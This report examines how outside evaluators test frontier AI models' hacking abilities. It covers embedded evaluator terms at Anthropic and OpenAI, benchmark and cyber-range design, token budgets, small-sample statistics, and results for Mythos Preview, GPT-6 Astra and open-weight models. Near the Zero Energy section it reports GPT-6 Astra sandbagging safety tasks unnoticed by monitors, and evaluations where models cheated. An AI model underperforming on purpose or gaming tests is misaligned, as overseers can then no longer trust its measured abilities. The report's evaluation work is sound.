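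On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto a report, though it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows the terms for three of the teams.

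| Team | Size and length of stay | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, no announced end | Risk assessments, beginning with how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions; findings from staff conversations need separate support |
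| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

METR's work at OpenAI begins by studying misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training where a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

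None of OpenAI's four assessments tests hacking ability. A specialist OpenAI hires to test that may still have to work under the older kind of contract, so the new publication rights may not help readers of a cyber report.

The new terms are also narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to its staff. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any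 substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives employees less reason to mention a problem that left no other evidence.

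### Independence and access

Outsiders can study a downloadable model without permission. For a closed model, only the developer can switch off the safeguards or open the training records, and it can set conditions for doing so. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even though both had publicly promised them editorial freedom. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have prevented an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

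These fears are reasonable, but information about a model's risks is often commercially valuable too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

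The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much a developer will remove from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had read only a report that Anthropic had written. The later team had more freedom to publish but lost far more of its evidence, probably because it had seen far more secret material.

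Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took none from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. But an evaluator that needs access to closed models still depends on the companies that provide it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff is too small and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. The comparison with bank supervisors fails because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor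 the way Anthropic can cut off METR's access.

Even a fully independent auditor would need a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence and not just an evaluator's verdict. Hacking tests are easier to check, because a model either reaches the protected data or doesn't, and a second team with the same access can repeat the run. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

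Conflicts of interest therefore affect a report differently depending on whether the model succeeded or failed. If a tester whom the developer chose and paid reports that a model broke into a well-defended system, the developer's influence is hardly a reason to doubt it, although a tester that sells security services may exaggerate what the result means. The developer can much more easily influence a report that the model failed, even without dishonesty. It may have supplied a weaker version, allowed only a few days for testing or left the most worrying ability out of the scope. Readers can judge such a report only if the tester is free to publish those conditions, and publishing them would reveal few trade secrets.

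## How is a test of attack ability built and scored?

When testers build a test, they set most of the conditions that affect its result, including the target, the goal, the model's starting position and tools, and how much computing it may use. Targets range from puzzles that run in a few small containers to ordinary phones and databases with no planted weaknesses. More realistic targets generally cost more to build, and their scores are often harder to interpret.

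### Single puzzles

A model succeeds at a capture-the-flag task by finding hidden data, and a program can check its answer. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that this suited the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which often has only a short time with a model before release.

Puzzles take little work to build. Testers can adapt them from hacking competitions, which also supply data on how quickly people solved them. For custom puzzles, testers have to collect that data themselves. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its own suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

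*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades partial progress because an all-or-nothing score doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model receives a description of a flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. The benchmark then automatically checks for 16 abilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside the engine's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain such attacks), getting outside the sandbox, and taking over the program. Many older benchmarks counted a crash as success, so they gave the same score to a model that could only crash the program and one that could take it over. In May 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, took over the program for 18 of the 41 flaws, while publicly available models often caused crashes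 but almost never got outside the sandbox.

Testers also have to decide whether an unexpected route counts. ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 patched flaws, gives credit only if the model exploits the flaw it was told about. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. The 157 is the better measure of skill at exploiting a given flaw, though a criminal would care about all 226.

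Puzzles leave out most of what an intruder does between exploits. Ghanem points out that the machines nearly always run Linux, that they can usually all reach each other over the network, and that the puzzles contain few false trails. Much of a real intrusion is tedious searching, which competition designers avoid because it would bore the players. In the hospital from the earlier examples, an intruder would first have to work out which of several hundred computers mattered.

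### Multi-stage scenarios

A model can be good at each part of an attack and still fail when each step depends on the one before. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a set of tests for this problem. The company studies real incidents, extracts the attackers' decisions and constraints, and arranges them as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new environment around the tree. The simplest tests require a single skill. At the next level, the model must follow one branch of the tree through several steps, and in a full campaign it must choose among several routes, some of them dead ends. Some scenarios include simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others.

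The model succeeds if it completes the operation. Irregular also records how the model fails, for example by choosing a wrong branch or attempting something that the state of the network makes impossible.

Irregular doesn't say what a scenario costs to build, but each one requires research into real incidents and a set of websites, machines and characters that are new to every model. This is probably why the suite is small. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 59% and solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. The average is more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance, while the number of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant to one who can keep trying.

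Irregular acknowledges that simulated organisations lack some of the complexity and human behaviour of real ones. Its instruments are also too coarse to show exactly how small errors build up over a long operation, and the scenarios don't yet fully cover several models working together.

### Simulated networks

On a cyber range, the model has to work its way through a whole network. AISI's ranges are chains of steps that begin once the attacker has a foothold, so they do not test how a model would first get access, for instance by deceiving an employee. Testers count the steps completed, and a run is a full success only if the model reaches the end.

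Good ranges need firewalls, several operating systems, and clues that make sense across machines, such as a document on one computer that describes another part of the network. Such consistent clues are hard to generate automatically. Ghanem suspects that few suitable ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

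The designers of a range usually build a route through it, so the problem is known to be solvable. The Zero Energy range has no built-in route, but two OpenAI models found ways through it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's earlier ranges also had no active defenders.

Testers can avoid the artificiality by using a live network. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested seven AI agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. But testers can't reset a working university's network to give every contestant the same starting position.

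### Real software with no planted flaw

Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges use real products that Irregular can reset. Irregular sets the model's starting access and its objective, such as reading a protected file, but the model must find its own route. A run is a full success only if the model reaches the objective, though Irregular gives partial credit for progress such as discovering a real flaw.

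Nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is, so Irregular estimates this from features such as the programming language, how thoroughly researchers have already searched the software, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then compares these predictions with models' results. So far the predictions look rough. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra also did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither solved an Elite challenge. Irregular advises against drawing strong conclusions from any single challenge.

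Irregular had been working on FrontierCyber for about six months when it announced the benchmark. A challenge may have no route from the starting position to the objective, so failing to solve one is weaker evidence of inability than failing to solve a puzzle designed to have a solution. The benchmark also doesn't always run real software in its normal configuration. In one challenge where GPT-6 Astra exploited a browser, Irregular had switched off a sandbox that would normally have limited the damage.

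### AISI's two-range study

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released from August 2024 to February 2026, on two ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. The other simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. AISI gave the models different computing budgets, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes).

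With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the company network, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. Allowing 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, and this required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps and never got past 3, but they were the first to complete any steps reliably.

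The 22 steps are 69% of the total, but AISI estimates that they would take an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours, or 43%. The last ten steps therefore account for more than half of the work, so counting steps makes the best run look closer to finishing than it was. The hours are also uncertain, because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an estimate of 20 hours for the same range.

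Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. The average number of steps is about a + b × log₁₀(tokens), where a and b depend on the model, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds about b steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens in AISI's later evaluation, so b is about 6 and each doubling of the budget adds a little under 2 steps. If that continued, Opus 4.6 would average 22 steps with a billion tokens. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, averaged 22 with 100 million. Switching to the newer model therefore raised the average on this range about as much as a tenfold increase in the budget would have.

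The trend can't continue forever, because the range has only 32 steps. AISI saw no plateau in the original study, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, later found that two of five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens. These were Mythos Preview, at a high score, and Sonnet 4.5, which had apparently reached the limit of its ability at a low score.

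A fixed sequence of steps can also hide abilities. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested didn't finish the industrial range because it got stuck in the office systems that come before the industrial equipment. Its failure was therefore poor evidence about its skill with that equipment. A later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Why a score needs its budget

AISI estimates the longest task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this was roughly 2 hours for the leading models with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Quoting only the 2-hour figure would understate the models' ability by a factor of seven. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it a little earlier, takes an expert 12 hours.

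Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight token budget cuts off the hardest ones first. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, and millions on one that would take an hour. No model that AISI tested finished the 32-step range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could finish it.

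Many attackers can afford larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, gives an average cost of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens, with a maximum below $60, on self-contained tasks rather than ranges. Testing is expensive because testers repeat many tasks many times. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If twenty attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, a success costs $50. As the budget per attempt rises, this figure usually falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly into runs that fail anyway.

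Testers disagree on which unit to use for a limit. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, each with some thinking and one use of a tool. They argue that a spending limit penalises expensive models, and a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow that day. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. A turn limit isn't entirely neutral either, because one model may think for much longer than another before it acts.

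The budget is only one part of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. In a long run, for example, a model runs out of room for its record of the work, so AISI has it replace the older parts with a summary. Lee and Brumley tested the effect of such choices by running models in a standard set-up, with coaching messages along the way, and with the developer's own software. For one flaw, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox in the standard set-up but couldn't take over the program. With OpenAI's software, it could. Coaching helped some models and hindered others.

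A score is therefore evidence of what a model can do with at least that much help, and an attacker who puts in more effort may get more out of the model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets. The low end indicates what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end is closer to what a state could do.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's puzzle suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that small budget partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time limit for the best models. The budget allows comparisons with older models but understates what the new ones can do.

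A test that every model fails is no better at separating them than one that every model passes. When Irregular introduced its scenario suite in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, no model it had tested could solve any of the scenarios, although models had mostly saturated its single-task tests. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the scenarios may not stay useful for long either.

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's answers or something close to them. Puzzles from public competitions are especially vulnerable because players publish their solutions. ExploitBench has a similar problem because the flaws it uses have public patches. Lee and Brumley also published their code and the full records of the public models' runs, which lets others check the work but could give later models more to learn from.

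GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The test was then saturated for OpenAI's purposes, and the score didn't show how much the model had remembered. OpenAI therefore built an internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, labelled June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra still took over the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, which it can't have learned about from public reports. Memory alone doesn't explain its ability well, although it may have contributed to the perfect score.

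Outsiders can't run the new test, and the flaws it contains will no longer be new to later models, which developers will train on more recent material. Irregular keeps its own test, CyScenarioBench, private so that models can't learn the scenarios, and accepts that outsiders can't run it.

### What a small number of runs can establish

The same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers can only estimate its success rate. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of about 78% would do this 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), and a model with a lower rate would do it less often, so 78% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate.

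The same calculation applies to failures. A model with a 22% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing twelve times in a row, so twelve straight failures put an upper bound of about 22% on the success rate. Further failures lower this bound slowly.

| Result | One-sided 95% bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 successes in 12 runs | At least 78% |
| 0 successes in 12 runs | At most 22% |
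| 0 successes in 50 runs | At most 5.8% |
| 0 successes in 299 runs | At most 1.0% |

Small samples also make models hard to compare. The first version of Mythos Preview solved the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later version solved it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would give the later one a lead at least this large about 18% of the time, given nine successes in total. The later version's success on the industrial range is better evidence that it had improved.

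These bounds apply only to more runs on the same network with the same set-up. Testers who run the model twelve times on Zero Energy have still tested it on only one network, so they can't conclude that it would get into 78% of companies.

Many attempts can make up for a low success rate, as in the earlier example of a model that succeeds in one run out of twenty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)ⁿ. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into each target. A test of twelve runs will then produce no successes 89% of the time, and the testers may well report that the model can't carry out the attack. But an attacker who tries 300 independent targets has a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

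Testers would need 299 straight failures to rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence. Faisal puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy at about $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes. At that rate, 299 runs would cost about $15,000 and occupy one copy of the network for 66 days. Failed runs would probably take longer, since a model that hasn't reached its goal tends to continue until its budget runs out.

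The formula is wrong when the attempts are not independent. After one failed attack, a hospital may warn others or the model's developer may close the attacker's account, which makes later successes less likely. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed. Targets may also share a weakness. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same booking software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a flaw the model can exploit. If success depends only on that flaw, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting into all 300 hospitals and otherwise gets into none. The chance of getting into at least one is therefore 1% instead of 95%, but the expected number of victims is three in both cases.

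## What have the tests found current models able to do?

In 2024, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete hacking tasks meant for beginners. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network that specialists had spent months trying to secure. The tests in between used very different targets and gave the models different starting positions, so their scores mean little unless the reader knows those conditions.

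### The first complete attacks on a simulated network

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a test company network from AISI's earlier study of computing budgets. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and its designers planted a route through it. Mythos Preview got from a foothold to control of the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

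AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the machines, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and said it would build harder ones.

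OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones soon afterwards, also in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. If a single developer had held back its model, that would therefore not have kept this level of ability out of circulation for long. The research group Epoch AI notes that some sceptics argued against alarm by pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Their point about harm is fair, but the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about ability, because harm also depends on the safeguards and on what attackers choose to do.

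AISI's estimates of the length of the longest task that a model can reliably complete have also risen quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, a little under a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

These estimates are based on few models and few long tasks, so the exact rate is uncertain. But the rapid growth doesn't depend on one unusual model or one set of tasks. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering.

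### GPT-6 Astra against real products

A simulated network can contain mistakes that a real company would have fixed. The autumn tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also included real products. Some of these were hardened, meaning their makers had added layers of protection so that an attacker usually needs to exploit more than one flaw.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported on expert-led tests of GPT-6 Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into complete, working attacks on both. From these tests and the benchmark results, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

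OpenAI's announcement did not say how long the experts worked, how many attempts failed or how much they guided the model. The tests are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can defeat strong protections with expert help, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed or how much time and effort that would take. OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate, since it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. But it also had a commercial reason to exaggerate, since it benefits from a reputation for building the most powerful models.

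Irregular's assessment gives the success rates that OpenAI's account lacks. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model released in July, on the same version of each test.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (real products), all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
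| – Elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage operations), average success | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The largest gain was on the Easy challenges, which suggests that Irregular's rough difficulty labels reflect some real difference in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges. At the same assumed price per token, its successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

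GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including ones in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. These flaws differed greatly in seriousness, which a count of zero-days would not show. The database flaw could have let an attacker run commands on the server and reach its data, while the phone flaw allowed an app to change text messages it was only supposed to read.

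Evasion was the exception to the general improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once and succeeded on every attempt in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. The suite is too small to measure evasion precisely, though it did show improvement in the other categories. If the result holds more widely, it is good news for organisations that monitor their networks, because the model has become much better at breaking in but not much better at avoiding detection.

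Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict OpenAI's report of successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Part of the explanation may be that "hardened" has no agreed measure. The effort spent on each target may also have differed, because OpenAI's experts concentrated on a few targets, whereas Irregular ran the model through hundreds of challenges. OpenAI's result is therefore more relevant to the threat from attackers with a state's resources, and Irregular's success rates are more relevant to the threat from ordinary criminals.

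### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range with no built-in route, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. A model can solve it only by finding a route that all three organisations overlooked.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models:

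| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The success rates of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are too similar to rank the two models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost well under half as much. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five-hour run in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's best, and some coverage contrasted it with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. To compare the model's skill with people's, testers would need to put human attackers on the same range.

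How the models succeeded may matter more than their speed. According to Constantin, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. The Astra models kept going until they found a new route, whereas an attacker who only applies known techniques gets stuck when a company has closed the known routes.

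This result is limited evidence about a real attack, partly because AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. OpenAI told the Guardian that it later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for users who want broader access. Someone with an ordinary account therefore couldn't expect to repeat the test.

The network had automatic security controls but no active defenders, so Zero Energy can't show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do real damage while people were trying to stop it. AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and this range provides only part of that.

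The test network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This made some things harder for the models, which had fewer ways in and no employees to deceive, but it left them less to search. The models also had no internet access, which was probably a disadvantage, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools.

AISI made a set-up mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively began as intruders with a foothold. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test starting inside and starting outside separately in the next version. The mistake does make Zero Energy easier to compare with The Last Ones, where the attacker also starts inside. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly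 harder but can't quantify the difference.

Despite these advantages, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so the test couldn't show where it would start to fail. A harder network, a larger budget or better tools might reveal more ability. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't prove that it lacks the ability.

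A model may also do less than it can. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model quietly underperformed on some of OpenAI's safety research tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. The same behaviour in a test of hacking ability would make the score too low. Cheating makes scores too high, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A success therefore establishes a minimum level of ability only if testers have checked how the model achieved it.

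Even then, the result is a lower bound only on what the model can do on that network. Its success rate against real companies could be lower, because a security team might notice the intruder after an hour. The NCSC drew a similar distinction in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency did not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the agency thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards. It expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

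### Where the testers agree

The best-supported finding is that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all found this, using exploit tests, real products and a simulated network. OpenAI supplied the models to the other two, so the tests were not fully independent, but that is little reason to doubt successes on such different targets.

OpenAI and Irregular also agree that models can find unknown flaws in real products, since both saw GPT-6 Astra do it. Such claims are unusually easy to check because the people who maintain the product can confirm whether a reported flaw exists.

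Models from several developers can take over a weakly defended network. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have completed The Last Ones, and so has one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They all did this on the same simulated network, so the results are better evidence that the ability is widespread than that it carries over to other networks.

The Zero Energy results come from one tester, one network and one developer's models. AISI plans to run other companies' models on the range, and until then nobody can tell from it whether OpenAI is ahead. The evasion result comes only from Irregular, and the results on attacking the hardened browser and operating system come only from OpenAI. However, AISI says that the Zero Energy results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI based on those attacks.

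### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

All the strongest results above come from closed models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have consistently been weaker at hacking in AISI's tests. AISI measures how far behind they are by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and comparing the release dates.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was released in June. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, on standalone hacking tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on cyber ranges. AISI is less confident in the range comparison because it has fewer ranges than standalone tasks, and because a model that stalls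 on a range may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

Both closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came before the large improvement of April 2026, so the estimate doesn't establish how long open-weight developers would need to catch up with Mythos Preview. AISI may also have slightly overestimated the gap, because it made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability.

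Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July and later became available for download. TechInformed reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, after the testers had given it access to the network. Mythos Preview had first done so about three months earlier, and it succeeded more often. Kimi K3 was much further behind on exploit development. The technology site The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. It did not fully take over the program for any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading US models did so for 20. According to the joint British and American assessment published by NIST, Kimi K3 is significantly weaker than the newest leading models at exploit development.

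The gap gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without dependable safeguards. Users can often remove an open-weight model's trained refusals with little effort, and in AISI's tests refusals were little obstacle even without such changes. A score obtained with the safeguards off is close to what every user can get from an open-weight model, but it is an upper limit for most users of a closed model.

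Open-weight models can also be very cheap. At advertised prices, AI Security Institute researchers put the cost of a run of 100 million tokens on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than the Opus models and GLM-5.2, and repeated runs don't help if a model cannot break into the target at all. But for easier targets, a cheap model that sometimes succeeds may be a better choice than an expensive one that usually does.

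*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency partly blamed cheap, capable open models, though none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

More recent AISI work puts the gap at four to six months, according to KBY Technologies, and the NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach abilities comparable to those seen on Zero Energy. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so with a gap of that length, an open-weight equivalent would appear between mid-March and mid-May 2027. That estimate assumes that open-weight developers can reproduce the improvements since April as quickly as earlier ones, but Kimi K3's exploit scores suggest they may take longer.

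## How much does AI help a human attacker?

Most of the results so far come from models attacking alone, but many attackers will work with a model. To measure how much the model helps them, known as uplift, testers also need to know how the same kind of people would do without it. If a share p₁ of people complete an attack with AI and a share p₀ complete it without, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. A model's score when it attacks alone measures neither share. A model that solves 90% of a set of puzzles on its own may still be little help to a beginner who can't explain to it what has gone wrong.

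### Why uplift needs a controlled trial

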